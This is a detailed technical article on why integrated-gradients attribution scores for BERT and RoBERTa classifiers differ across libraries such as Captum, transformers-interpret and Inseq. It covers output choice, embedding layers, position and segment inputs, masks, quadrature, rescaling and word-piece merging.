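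In the Captum tutorial on question answering, the model gives every token a logit for being the start of the answer, and the scores explain the highest of these logits. The code picks the highest logit again at each point on the path from the baseline to the real text, so it may use one token's logit near the baseline and another's near the real text. The scores then add up to the rise in the highest logit, which can be smaller than the rise in the logit of the token chosen for the real text. The tutorial also prints a softmax probability of 0.72 beside the scores, so it is easy to assume, wrongly, that they explain that probability.

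For a sentiment classifier, the equivalent shortcut would return the larger of the two logits. With the numbers above, the output would start at 0.5, the negative logit on the baseline, and end at 3, the positive logit on the text, so the scores would add up to 2.5 instead of 3.2. Choosing the class once, on the real text, and keeping it fixed along the path avoids the problem.

Interpreto explains logits by default, whereas Alibi's worked example wraps DistilBERT in a function that applies softmax, so its scores explain a probability.

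transformers-interpret picks the class for the user. It explains the predicted class unless the user names another, which is convenient for one text but can confuse a comparison of several. In a review that the model labels negative, a positive score for "awful" means that the word pushed towards "negative". In a review labelled positive, the same score would mean the opposite. Naming the class explicitly keeps the signs comparable.

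The documentation doesn't directly state whether the package computes attributions for logits or probabilities. In the README on PyPI, Pierse requests attributions for the "NEGATIVE" class on "I love you, I like you, I also kinda dislike you" and says that with a binary classifier this gives "the inverse attributions". This is exactly true for probabilities but generally not for single logits.

Stronger evidence comes from the README's example of scoring every label at once. For each token in a mixed film review that ends "My parents hated it", the package prints seven scores, one for each of the classifier's emotion labels. If those scores explain softmax probabilities, a token's seven raw scores must add up to zero, because the seven probabilities always add up to 1. The package rescales the scores for each label separately, so the printed scores need not add up to zero. But if they explain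 probabilities, there must be seven positive weights, one per label and the same for every token, that undo the rescaling and make each token's weighted scores add up to zero.

Such weights exist. With the weight for "fear" set to 1, the scores of six tokens are enough to work out the other six weights. The table applies them to "film", which was not among those six tokens:

| Label | Weight | Published score of "film" | Product |
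|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 0.204 | −0.141 | −0.0287 |
| disgust | 0.852 | −0.041 | −0.0348 |
| fear | 1 | 0.099 | 0.0988 |
| joy | 0.030 | 0.216 | 0.0066 |
| neutral | 0.473 | −0.021 | −0.0100 |
| sadness | 0.171 | −0.142 | −0.0242 |
| surprise | 0.045 | −0.169 | −0.0077 |
| Total | | | 0.0000 |

With the same weights, the total for each of the other 18 text tokens is within 0.0001 of zero. Logit scores would not generally satisfy such an exact relation, so these scores almost certainly explain softmax probabilities. This explainer extends the package's ordinary text classifier explainer, which therefore very likely explained a softmax probability too. If so, a Captum script that explains a logit would produce different scores from transformers-interpret even if every other setting matched.

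The multi-label numbers first appeared in the notes for version 0.6.0, and the package may have changed since. Version 0.10.0 has the title "Fix Multi Label Activations". Its notes on ecosyste.ms refer to an issue for the motivation and give no other details. The activation here is the function that turns logits into final outputs, and the most likely fix was to replace softmax with the sigmoid, which treats each label separately:

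$$q_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}, \qquad \frac{\partial q_k}{\partial x_i} = q_k(1 - q_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Softmax suits models that choose one label, because raising one label's probability lowers the others. Multi-label models can give a message both "anger" and "sadness", so a high value for one shouldn't lower the other. These models apply a sigmoid to each logit separately, so the scores for "anger" depend only on the "anger" logit. With the positive logit from the earlier example, the sigmoid output rises from 0.45 on the baseline to 0.95 on the text, so the scores add up to 0.50 instead of 0.66.

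Hugging Face's software can apply either a softmax or a sigmoid to the same logits. In the forum thread *Different outputs when using pipeline*, a user named Jack found that applying a sigmoid to a model's logits gave completely different probabilities from those returned by Hugging Face's prediction pipeline. Another user traced the same symptom to a missing setting that marks the model as multi-label. Attribution scripts have the same ambiguity, so their authors should check which function the classifier used in training.

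The README still shows the scores from version 0.6.0, so running its example on version 0.10.0 may give different numbers. If no set of positive weights makes the new scores cancel out, the package no longer explains softmax probabilities for that model.

### Before or after normalisation

Once two scripts explain the same output, the next thing to compare is the layer at which each draws its path. BERT's embedding layer adds the word, position and segment vectors of each token, but it then normalises the sum before passing it on. If $w_t$, $p_t$ and $s_t$ are the three vectors at position $t$, the layer computes

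$$u_t = w_t + p_t + s_t, \qquad h_t = \gamma \odot \frac{u_t - \mu(u_t)}{\sigma(u_t)} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the 768 numbers in $u_t$, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, adjusted by a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. BERT learned the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. LayerNorm, as this step is called, gives the numbers in every vector a standard spread, then rescales and shifts them.

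A script that attributes to the whole embedding layer draws a straight line between the normalised vectors of the baseline and the text. One that attributes to the word embeddings draws the line between the word vectors, and LayerNorm then acts on every point along it. If $\mathrm{LN}$ stands for LayerNorm and a prime marks the baseline, the next layer receives

$$h_t^{\text{whole}}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{LN}(u'_t) + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(u_t)$$

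$$h_t^{\text{word}}(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\big(w'_t + \alpha(w_t - w'_t) + p_t + s_t\big)$$

If both scripts keep the real positions and segments in the baseline, the two paths have the same start and end, so completeness requires the scores to have the same total. The second path is usually curved, because LayerNorm divides by a spread that changes with $\alpha$. One token's normalised vector may cover most of its distance early on the path, while another's covers most of it late.

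This uneven movement can change the scores. In a toy model whose output is the product of two token values, each rising from 0 to 1, both tokens score 1/2 if the values rise at the same rate. If the second value lags, so that it equals $\alpha^2$ when the first equals $\alpha$, the first token scores $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$ and the second scores $\int_0^1 \alpha \cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 2/3$. The scores total 1 in both cases, but the lagging token gets more credit because most of its rise happens when the other value is already high.

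The advantage of attributing to the word embeddings is that every point on the path passes through LayerNorm, so the next layer receives vectors with the same spread as in training. On the whole-layer path, the vectors between the endpoints have the wrong spread. Halfway between two uncorrelated vectors, for example, the spread before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied is only about 71 percent of normal. But the word vectors halfway along the word path don't belong to any real word, so neither path stays entirely within the kind of inputs BERT was trained on.

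The whole-layer path is simpler for treating everything about a token as one unit. But if the baseline keeps the real positions and segments, the whole-layer score, despite its name, measures only the effect of replacing the word, just as the word-embedding score does. To include the effect of position, the baseline has to change the position vectors too.

In code, the choice can be as small as writing `model.bert.embeddings` or `model.bert.embeddings.word_embeddings`. Captum also has an older tool that replaces a named embedding layer with one that accepts ready-made vectors, and the choice between the same two names determines where that path runs. People sometimes call either one the "word embedding layer", so a description in words may not be enough to reproduce a result.

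Hugging Face's BERT also accepts ready-made vectors through an input called `inputs_embeds`, but it treats them as word embeddings, so it adds position and segment embeddings and normalises the sum. In its section on deeper layers, Captum's tutorial passes the output of the whole embedding layer to this input. The model therefore adds the position and segment embeddings twice and normalises twice. Anyone who copies that code to run integrated gradients on a classifier will explain the classifier's output on a distorted version of the text.

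### Two questions from Captum users

Two users noticed that the choice of embedding layer affects the scores and asked Captum's developers about it on GitHub. One was Pierse, who had just published transformers-interpret. Lightrun's *Why choose model.embeddings over model.embeddings.word_embeddings* copies part of the discussion, including his question. Pierse had tried word embeddings instead of the whole embedding layer and found that with some models the scores could change "quite a bit" for certain words. He gave no figures, so his report is evidence that the effect exists but not of how large it is.

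Pierse also found that scoring the position or segment embeddings on their own gave "nan" (not a number) for every word. In March 2021 he traced the problem to his test model, DistilBERT, which doesn't accept position or segment numbers as inputs. The model probably created the same positions for the text and the baseline, which would make every position score zero. Rescaling the scores by their overall size would then divide zero by zero. A Captum maintainer showed him that the layer method can take several inputs at once, and he reported that this "worked perfectly".

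transformers-interpret still uses word embeddings by default, although an early list of plans on PyPI included attributions for several types of embedding "rather than just the word embeddings". A Captum script that follows the first half of the BERT tutorial, which uses the whole layer, will thus draw a different path from transformers-interpret even if it copies the package's baseline exactly.

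The second user, LopezGG, was working through that tutorial, in which the model answers "What is important to us?" from a short passage. According to Lightrun's *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer*, which copies the exchange, the score of "What" for the start of the answer was 0.3861 with the whole embedding layer. Its scores with the word, segment and position embeddings were 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07, which add up to only 0.08. LopezGG asked whether this difference was expected.

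In September 2020 the maintainer Narine Kokhlikyan pointed to LayerNorm and dropout, which follow the addition of the three vectors, and suggested attributing to the inputs of LayerNorm. Dropout switches off random numbers during training. It should have no effect here, because the tutorial puts the model in evaluation mode. LayerNorm is a real cause, and the algebra supports the suggestion. The sum $u_t$ changes by the same amount whether the change comes from $w_t$, $p_t$ or $s_t$, so the output has the same gradient with respect to all four. If the three parts move together from their baselines,

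$$(u_t - u'_t)\cdot\bar g_t = (w_t - w'_t)\cdot\bar g_t + (p_t - p'_t)\cdot\bar g_t + (s_t - s'_t)\cdot\bar g_t$$

where $\bar g_t$ is the gradient averaged along the path. Before LayerNorm, the parts add up exactly. After it, they need not.

But LayerNorm is probably only part of the explanation. In the current tutorial, the whole-layer run keeps the real position and segment numbers in its baseline, while the run on separate embeddings sets them all to zero. Because the two runs start from different inputs, even their totals can differ. The tutorial also rescales each list of scores by its own size, so 0.02 for the word embedding and 0.3861 for the whole layer aren't in the same units. Even without LayerNorm, adding the three rescaled parts wouldn't give the whole-layer score.

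LopezGG used an older version, which may have differed in other ways. In January 2021 Kokhlikyan wrote, in a comment copied by Lightrun, that the separate-embedding part still used the tool that replaces embedding layers. The segment score of −0.01 for "What" also suggests a difference. "What" is in the first segment, numbered 0, so the current baseline leaves its segment vector unchanged and its segment score must be exactly zero. LopezGG never reported trying the suggested fix and wrote in March 2021 that the question was no longer a priority.

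The current tutorial has a related error in its table of the five highest scores for each type of embedding. For the segment column, the code selects the right tokens but pairs them with the word-embedding scores. The word and segment scores therefore look equal because of a coding error and not because of how BERT behaves.

A cleaner comparison would score the whole embedding layer and the word embeddings alone with the same output, the same fixed positions and segments, and no rescaling. Both sets of scores should then add up to the same total, apart from approximation error. If they do, any difference at "What" comes from the integration path. If the totals differ by more than the convergence deltas allow, the scripts still differ in the output or the baseline, so the embedding layer isn't the only cause. Captum can also score a layer's inputs instead of its outputs, so the same script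 could test Kokhlikyan's suggestion at LayerNorm.

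## Model inputs that a library rebuilds or holds fixed

Two scripts that use the same text, baseline, output and layer may still compute attributions for different runs of the model, because BERT takes more than token IDs. A full call also includes a position number and a segment number for each token, and an attention mask in which 1 marks a position to read and 0 marks padding. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a sentence of eight tokens shares a batch with one of 19, so its mask has eight 1s followed by eleven 0s.

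Most users never see the attention mask, segment numbers or position numbers, because the tokenizer supplies the first two and the model generates the third. An attribution library may build its own, partly because it needs a baseline version of each. If it builds them wrongly, it explains a prediction that the model doesn't make in normal use, and users can't tell this from the displayed scores.

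### Position numbers in RoBERTa

BERT numbers its positions from 0. RoBERTa starts at 2, one above its padding token's ID of 1. Hugging Face's RoBERTa code follows this rule, and a comment in the code of vLLM, a program for serving language models, adds that the numbering has to skip padding tokens. The model's position table has one vector for each number. According to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *PyTorch version*, this offset is why RoBERTa's table has 514 rows although a text can have only 512 tokens. Text uses rows 2 to 513, row 1 is for padding, and row 0 is unused.

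transformers-interpret built position numbers automatically, in a way that worked for most BERT-based models. With RoBERTa, users found that the model's outputs inside the package didn't match its outputs in Hugging Face's own software. Four of them (dvsrepo, jogonba2, databill86 and VDuchauffour) helped to track down the cause over about a year, under issue 65. In the notes for release 0.8.1, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, Pierse wrote that the package had been passing "completely incorrect values" for the positions and that this looked like the main culprit.

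The notes don't list the wrong values. If the package numbered from 0, as BERT does, the film sentence in its 0.2.0 release notes would have started like this:

| Token | RoBERTa's number | Number counted from 0 | Normal use of that row in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 2 | 0 | none |
| This | 3 | 1 | padding |
| was | 4 | 2 | start marker |
| a | 5 | 3 | first word |
| really | 6 | 4 | second word |

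Every token gets the vector that belongs two places earlier. From the third token on, the vectors are in the right order, so the model may still label many texts correctly, which would make the fault hard to notice.

The published scores fit this numbering. When the package scored the position vectors of that sentence, "was" got 0.975 and the next largest score was 0.113, for "good". The squares of the scores add up to 1, so "was" accounts for 95 percent of the total. It is hard to see why its position would matter so much in a film review unless the package had given it the start marker's vector. "This" scored only −0.012, which makes sense if both its real and baseline numbers pointed to rows that text never uses. The start marker's score of exactly 0, already traced to a baseline of 0, also fits, because it would be very unlikely if the marker's number in the text were 2, as in RoBERTa.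 These three scores would be an odd coincidence otherwise, though one sentence isn't proof.

The word scores for the same sentence are also suspect. In "This was a really good film I enjoyed it a lot", "This" scored −0.324 and "good" −0.060, although the review is positive. RoBERTa may have treated the words that way, but probably while it had the wrong positions. The same doubt applies to the seven-emotion scores in the README, which come from a small relative of RoBERTa and also predate release 0.8.1. The earlier inference that those scores explain softmax probabilities still holds, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever positions the model receives.

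Since release 0.8.1, the package has passed no position numbers to certain architectures, so those models create their own. Pierse described this as a workaround, not a full fix, and hoped to build RoBERTa-compatible numbers later. No such work appears in the notes for later releases. Anyone relying on RoBERTa scores from before 0.8.1 should recompute them.

### Segment numbers and unexplained labels

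Segment numbers caused a more visible failure. On GitHub, users report that the package stops with an "index out of range" error on XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa), CamemBERT and XLNet. One user traced the XLM-RoBERTa error to a function that gives tokens segment number 0 up to a recorded separator index and 1 after it. In that user's run, the last token got a 1, but XLM-RoBERTa has a segment vector only for 0, so the lookup failed.

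The user's fix sets all segment numbers to 0 for XLM-RoBERTa, which stops the crash. But XLM-RoBERTa also numbers positions the way RoBERTa does, so the fixed run may still have the wrong positions unless the package treats the model as one of the exceptions.

BERT has two segment vectors, so the same function would not cause an error with BERT. For a single text, BERT's tokenizer assigns every token to segment 0. If the package treats BERT as it treated XLM-RoBERTa, it assigns the final [SEP] to segment 1, as though it belonged to a second text. The input then differs from the one in the user's own run, though the effect on the prediction may be tiny. DistilBERT, which the README uses for "I love you, I like you", takes no segment numbers, so it avoids the problem.

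The likely origin is an off-by-one error in Captum's BERT tutorial. The tutorial's question has six tokens, and the code records 6 as the index of the [SEP] that follows. But [CLS] occupies index 0, so that [SEP] is at index 7, and the code gives it segment 1. BERT's convention puts that [SEP] in segment 0 with the question.

Another complaint about transformers-interpret has no confirmed cause. A user had fine-tuned a classifier for pairs of texts, and the package's explainer predicted a different label than the user got by running the same model on the same inputs. Changing the explainer to tokenize the texts the same way didn't help, and a second user reported a similar mismatch. Segment numbers are a plausible cause, because they mark where the second text in a pair begins. Position numbers could also be the cause if the model was a RoBERTa relative that the package didn't recognise.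 The mismatch could also come from the label names or the user's own evaluation code.

Comparing the logits is a better test for such faults than comparing the labels, since a classifier might return "positive" with probability 0.95 in one run and 0.60 in the other.

### What Captum holds fixed along the path

Captum's layer method also mixes real and baseline inputs, but by design. According to its source code, Captum runs the model on the real inputs at each step along the path (50 steps by default) and replaces only the vectors at the chosen layer. If the user asks for the convergence delta, Captum also runs the model normally on the real and the baseline inputs and compares the difference in output with the sum of the scores.

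Any input that doesn't pass through the chosen layer therefore keeps its real value along the path, even if the user supplied a baseline for it.

| Layer scored | Can change along the path | Keeps its real value |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | word vectors | positions, segments, mask |
| Whole embedding layer | word, position and segment vectors | mask |
| Word, position and segment embeddings together | all three sets of vectors | mask |

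The attention mask acts inside the layers above the embeddings, so it keeps its real value in every row. Captum's BERT tutorial passes the mask as an extra argument, so the model gets the same mask in every run. If a user instead passes it as an input with its own baseline, Captum uses the baseline mask only when it runs the model on the baseline, not along the path.

Let $F(x, m)$ be the output on vectors $x$ with mask $m$, and let $x'$ and $m'$ be the baseline's vectors and mask. With enough steps, the scores add up to $F(x, m) - F(x', m)$. The convergence check compares that sum with $F(x, m) - F(x', m')$, so the delta approaches

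$$\delta \to F(x', m') - F(x', m)$$

Suppose the "positive" logit is 3 on the text and −0.2 on a baseline of visible [PAD] tokens. If the baseline's own mask hides those tokens, the baseline logit might be 0.1 instead. The scores add up to 3 − (−0.2) = 3.2, but the comparison figure is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, so a delta of 0.3 remains however many steps are used.

At the embedding layer, the recorded vectors don't depend on the mask, so both ways of passing it give identical scores and only the delta differs. The lasting gap therefore isn't an error in the scores, but it does mean that they compare the text with visible padding instead of the masked baseline the user supplied.

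Users can create such a mismatch unintentionally. In the PyTorch forum thread *Why do captum's perturbation and IG treat input & target differently?*, a user scores a BERT multiple-choice model and passes token IDs, mask and segment numbers as inputs, without baselines. Captum then sets all three baselines to zero, so the baseline mask marks every position as padding. This still isn't equivalent to an empty text, because the attention weights at each position must add up to 1. The code in the thread doesn't request the delta, so the user had no way to notice the mismatch.

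Positions can cause the same kind of gap in RoBERTa when the model numbers them itself, as it does in transformers-interpret since release 0.8.1. RoBERTa's numbering skips padding, so in a baseline with [PAD] between the start and end markers, every [PAD] gets position 1 and the end marker gets position 3, however long the text is. A path through the word embeddings uses the real text's positions, but the baseline run used to compute the convergence delta uses the baseline's positions. The package probably fills its RoBERTa baseline with [PAD], in which case adding steps may not bring the delta to zero.

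Scoring RoBERTa's whole embedding layer closes this gap, because the baseline positions then become part of the path. But the end marker can then get a nonzero score because its position changes, even though the baseline keeps the token. A script that passes ready-made vectors avoids both effects, because Hugging Face's code can't detect padding in them and so numbers all the positions in sequence.

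### A delta that more steps did not reduce

One Captum user found a lasting delta with a DistilBERT-based model. The user scored the whole embedding layer and passed token IDs, segment numbers and the mask as inputs, each with its own baseline. The baseline text contained only start, end and padding tokens. With 300 steps, the delta was −0.001. Swapping the text and the baseline should only have reversed the sign of the total, but the delta became 0.387. Increasing the steps to 900 changed neither delta.

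Too few steps can't easily explain this, since tripling the number should have shrunk the larger delta. Dropout left on by mistake would have made the deltas vary between runs. Different masks would explain why they stayed the same. The swapped run uses the baseline's mask $m'$ along its whole path, so its delta approaches

$$\delta_{\text{swapped}} \to F(x, m) - F(x, m')$$

If $m'$ hides the padding tokens, as a tokenizer's mask normally would, the text and the baseline differ only at positions that $m'$ hides. A classifier that reads the first position gets no information from those positions, so $F(x, m') = F(x', m')$. Every score in the swapped run would then be zero, and its delta of 0.387 would be the entire difference in output between the text and the masked baseline. In the original run, the scores would add up to 0.386, and the small delta would mean that visible and hidden padding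 had almost the same effect on this model.

This explanation is an inference, because the user didn't show how they made the masks. The tutorial code fills the mask with 1s for any text. If the user did the same for the baseline, the masks were identical and the explanation is wrong. The user also mentions cases where the original run doesn't converge and the swapped one does, which is hard to reconcile with the two deltas given, where the reverse is true. With a mask that hides the padding, the swapped run would converge only if the text and the masked baseline had nearly the same output. Running the model on each text with each mask, four predictions in all, would show whether the explanation is right.

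### Baseline positions and the score of [SEP]

Baseline position and segment numbers of 0 would explain why the question-answering example on PyPI scores the two [SEP] tokens but not [CLS]. It isn't clear whether position or segment matters more, but position alone could be enough, because the baseline would move the [SEP] tokens from positions 7 and 39 to 0.

Segments could also contribute. The last [SEP] belongs to the second text, so its segment number is 1. The [SEP] after the question should have segment 0, which would leave position as the only possible cause of its score, but the package's rule may give it a 1 too. Rerunning the example with the real positions kept in the baseline would separate the two effects. If position is the whole cause, both [SEP] scores should fall to zero.

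A code comment in Captum's tutorial suggests a random order of positions as an alternative to all zeros. In this 40-token example, a random order would leave [CLS] at position 0 in one draw out of 40 on average. In the other draws, [CLS] would almost always get a nonzero score, even though the model and text are the same.

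## From vectors to displayed word scores

Two scripts can agree on the baseline, the output, the layer and every model input, and still print different scores for "love". Each script has to approximate an integral and then reduce 768 attributions per token to one number. Most scripts also rescale the results, and some merge word pieces before colouring the text. Some of these steps can change which word comes out on top, while others change only the size of the numbers:

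| Step | Common choices | Effect on the ranking of words |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating the integral | 50 Gauss-Legendre points; evenly spaced points | Can reorder words whose scores are close |
| Reducing a vector to one number | Sum, mean, length | Sum and mean always agree; length can give another order |
| Rescaling | Dividing by the length of the list or by its largest magnitude | None |
| Merging word pieces | Sum, mean, largest magnitude | Can reorder words |
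| Display | Colour range, hidden tokens, lists of top words | Colours and hiding keep the order; a top list can leave out the strongest word |

### Points along the path

By default, Captum takes the gradient at 50 points and combines the values by Gauss-Legendre quadrature. Users can instead choose one of four simpler rules based on evenly spaced points. Seldon's Alibi example also specifies 50 points and Gauss-Legendre quadrature. The README examples for transformers-interpret don't set the number of points, so they probably ran with Captum's default.

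A simple rule gives every point the same weight. Gauss-Legendre quadrature chooses both the points $\alpha_j$ and their weights $w_j$:

$$\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, g(\alpha_j)$$

With $m$ points, Gauss-Legendre gives the exact answer whenever $g$ is a polynomial of degree $2m-1$ or less. Suppose the gradient for one input number equals $\alpha^2$ along the path, so its true average is 1/3. A two-point rule that samples the start of each step uses $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ and returns 0.125. Two-point Gauss-Legendre uses points near 0.211 and 0.789 and returns exactly 1/3. Even with 50 points, the first rule returns 0.323, which is 3 percent too low.

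An error of 3 percent can reorder words with similar scores. Another input of the same size with a constant gradient of 0.330 should rank just below the first, but the 50-point simple rule ranks it above. The rule samples the gradient at the start of each step, so it underestimates the score of any word whose gradient grows towards the real text.

Gauss-Legendre points lie closer together near the ends of the path than in the middle. This helps in the earlier example, where half of the rise in probability came in the first 24 percent of the path, because about 16 of the 50 points fall in that stretch, compared with 12 for even spacing. Even spacing would work better for a sharp change halfway along the path, where its points are 0.02 apart and Gauss-Legendre points are about 0.031 apart.

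People who code the integral themselves usually start with the simple rule. A teaching notebook by Christopher Potts has a toy version that averages 50 gradients, starting at the baseline. It computes each point as `(base + (k/m)) * (x - base)`, which is correct only if the baseline is zero. With a baseline of 1 and an input of 3, the points should run from 1 to almost 3, but they run from 2 to almost 4. Anyone who reuses the code with [PAD] vectors as the baseline will integrate along the wrong path.

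There is little published evidence on how accurate 50 points are for BERT classifiers. The DistilBERT user mentioned earlier reported a convergence delta of −0.001 with 300 steps, for a single text. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) used enough steps to keep the delta below 0.05 for a Turkish-to-English translation model. The actual errors may have been much smaller than this tolerance. The tolerance is also loose for probabilities, which Inseq explains by default. If a probability rises by 0.5, a delta of 0.05 is a tenth of the total.

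The delta is therefore worth computing for each text and comparing with the change in output before any rescaling. A delta of 0.01 hardly matters if a logit has risen by 3.2, but it is a fifth of the change if a probability has risen by 0.05. Captum's BERT tutorial computes the delta for the whole embedding layer and passes it to the display function, but the displayed table has no column for it. Alibi has its own function for computing the delta, in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*.

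Doubling the number of steps is another test. If the order of the top words changes, the first run used too few steps. If the order stays the same but the delta is still large, the cause may be a mismatch between model inputs, and more steps won't fix that.

The batch size, which often appears beside the number of steps, determines how many points the computer processes at once. In Seldon's example, three texts with 50 points each need 150 gradient calculations, and a batch size of 5 splits them into 30 groups. Splitting the work saves memory and changes the scores only by rounding.

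### Sum or length

Seldon sums each token's vector of 768 attributions into one number, which preserves completeness. Captum's BERT tutorial also sums them, but then rescales the results.

A script can instead take the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Inseq does this by default and then divides the lengths by their total so that they sum to 1. A vector with components 0.5 and −0.5 has a sum of 0 but a length of 0.71. Length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the score for "positive".

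Here are three tokens with two components each, processed in both ways:

| Token | Components | Sum | Sum, list scaled to unit length | Length | Length, list scaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| but | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| dull | −0.2, −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Summing the components of each word's vector ranks "love" first and shows no effect for "but". Using the vector's length instead ranks "but" first and doesn't show that "dull" counted against the label. Rescaling the scores afterward can't make the two columns agree.

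The individual components don't mean anything by themselves, and their sizes depend on the coordinates in which the network stores its vectors. This weakens the argument for using length, which is that a sum of zero can hide large effects that cancel. Suppose that "but" differs from its baseline by (1, 1) and has an average gradient of (0.5, −0.5), which gives the components in the table. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees and reversing the rotation before the next layer doesn't change the model's outputs. But the difference becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −0.71), so both components are 0. The length drops from 0.71 to 0, while the sum remains 0.

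Length suits questions about how strongly an input matters, regardless of direction. Sarti and colleagues used it to compare attributions for 49 Turkish occupation words with how far the share of women in each occupation departs from half, in either direction. For a classifier, people usually want to know whether a word supported or opposed the label, so the sum is the better choice.

Averaging the 768 numbers instead of summing them divides every score by 768, so the ranking doesn't change. After rescaling, the two methods give identical scores.

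transformers-interpret must use one of these two. Its published scores include negative numbers, which rules out length. The relation found earlier among its seven emotion scores, which cancel once weighted, also requires a method that adds components with their signs. The package's other code follows the Captum tutorial closely, so it probably takes the sum.

Inseq's documentation is inconsistent about how the library turns a vector into a score by default. The quick-start guide gives the vector's length as the default for gradient methods. A comment in the source code describes a sum followed by rescaling, but the same class lists the mean as its default function. The function `sum_normalize_attributions` in another copy of the code, *torch utils*, suggests that the default changed between versions. Anyone who reports Inseq scores should therefore state the version and set the method explicitly.

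### Scaling a list to unit length

Because the squares of transformers-interpret's published scores for "I love you, I like you" add up to 1, the package must have divided each token's score by the length of the whole list:

$$\tilde s_t = \frac{s_t}{\sqrt{\sum_u s_u^2}}$$

This puts all the scores between −1 and 1 and keeps their order and signs, but it removes the original units. The published total of 2.08 can't be a change in probability, which is never more than 1.

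The word "love" has a score of 0.779 and accounts for 38 percent of the change in output, which is its score divided by the sum of the scores. The score does not mean that "love" makes up 78 percent of the explanation. Its share of the squared scores is 61 percent, but this does not measure its share of the change in output.

Users can recover the original scale if the list includes every token, the delta is small, and they know how much the output changed. They multiply each score by the change in output and divide by the sum of the scores. If the probability of "positive" had risen by 0.50, "love" would have contributed 0.779 × 0.50 / 2.08, or about 0.19.

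A non-zero score for [CLS] shrinks every word in a scaled list. Suppose that two words have raw scores of 0.40 and 0.10:

| Token | Raw score | Scaled with [CLS] at zero | Scaled with [CLS] at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 or 0.30 | 0 | 0.59 |
| First word | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Second word | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The words have the same raw scores in both cases, but both words look weaker in the second list. The first word still scores four times as much as the second. If one library's word scores are all the same multiple of another's, the two sets of scores differ only in scale.

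Sometimes the shrinkage is tiny. In the README's question-answering example on PyPI, leaving out the small scores of the two [SEP] tokens before rescaling would raise all the other scores by less than 1 percent. The score for "what" would go from 0.918 to 0.926.

Scaling scores to unit length also makes them hard to compare across texts. If only one token has a non-zero score, its scaled score is always 1 or −1, whether the probability moved by 0.9 or by 0.001. If every word contributes equally, each scores 0.5 in a four-word text but 0.1 in a 100-word text.

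The "Attribution Score" column in Captum's tutorial is also confusing. It shows 1.43 for the start of the answer and 2.00 for the end, but the code scales each vector of token scores to unit length before adding them up, so these totals don't measure how much either logit rose. For example, four raw scores of 0.1 add up to 0.4, but after scaling they are 0.5 each and add up to 2. One raw score of 4 beside three zeros becomes 1, so the text with ten times the change in output gets half the "Attribution Score".

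Scores for different labels can't be compared directly either, because the package scales each label's list separately. In the README's emotion example, "hated" scores 0.85 for anger and 0.51 for disgust. Multiplying these scores by the weights worked out earlier, 0.204 for anger and 0.852 for disgust, restores their original scale, up to a common factor, and gives 0.17 and 0.43. In that run, "hated" therefore raised the probability of disgust about two and a half times as much as that of anger. The run may have used the wrong RoBERTa positions, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

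Dividing by the largest magnitude in the list also preserves the ranking. Dividing by the signed total is riskier because a negative total would change the sign of every score and reverse the ranking. Even with a positive total, scores can exceed 100 percent. The sums for "love", "but" and "dull" above total 0.3, so dividing by the total gives 2, 0 and −1, or 200 percent for "love".

### Merging word pieces

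BERT's tokenizer splits rarer words and long numbers into pieces, so a script that reports one score per word has to combine the pieces' scores. Sarti and colleagues call aggregation a "fundamental but often overlooked step". The published examples from transformers-interpret leave the pieces separate, whereas Interpreto merges them by default.

In the example from the release notes on ecosyste.ms, a model scores how well a passage answers "How many people live in Berlin?". The passage gives the population as 3,520,031. The tokenizer splits the number into "3", a comma, "520", another comma, "03" and "##1". The last two score 0.0194 and −0.0244. Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023) include all four rules in this table:

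| Rule | "03" and "##1" | All six pieces of 3,520,031 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.005 | 0.240 |
| Mean | −0.002 | 0.040 |
| Largest magnitude, with its sign | −0.024 | 0.163 |
| Length | 0.031 | 0.178 |

The hash signs join only "03" and "##1", because the tokenizer treats the commas and the other digits as separate words. A script that merges only marked pieces therefore leaves the number in five parts, the highest of which scores 0.163. Adding the scores of all six pieces gives 0.240, the second-highest score in the passage, after "population" (0.357) and just above "inhabitants" (0.239). This difference matters because the number is the answer to the question. Taking the mean instead puts the number below "of" (0.097).

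The rule can also change how ordinary names rank. In the package's explanation of why a model labelled "Paris" as a place, the two pieces of "Macron" score 0.004 and 0.094. Summing them gives 0.099, which ranks "Macron" above "Emmanuel" (0.061), while averaging them gives 0.049 and ranks it below.

Summing the scores of a word's pieces is the natural rule for integrated gradients because it preserves completeness. The word's score is then the pieces' combined contribution, however the tokenizer split it. Averaging shrinks the scores of words with many pieces. Keeping only the score with the largest magnitude ignores the other pieces, so a word whose pieces score 0.30 and −0.29 looks strongly positive even though they almost cancel.

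When Inseq's merging tools combine the pieces of a word, they keep the score with the largest magnitude by default. They also look for the marker that another family of tokenizers places at the start of a word. According to the source code, if they find no such marker, they log a warning and leave the pieces unmerged. BERT users have to configure them to look for "##" and treat it as the continuation of a word.

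The order of operations also matters. Sarti and colleagues describe merging the pieces first and then reducing the vectors. The order makes no difference if both steps are sums, but it can if the reduction takes each vector's length. Suppose two pieces have the vectors (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.3). Adding the vectors first gives (0.1, 0.1), which has a length of 0.14. Taking the lengths first and then adding them gives 1.04, more than seven times as much.

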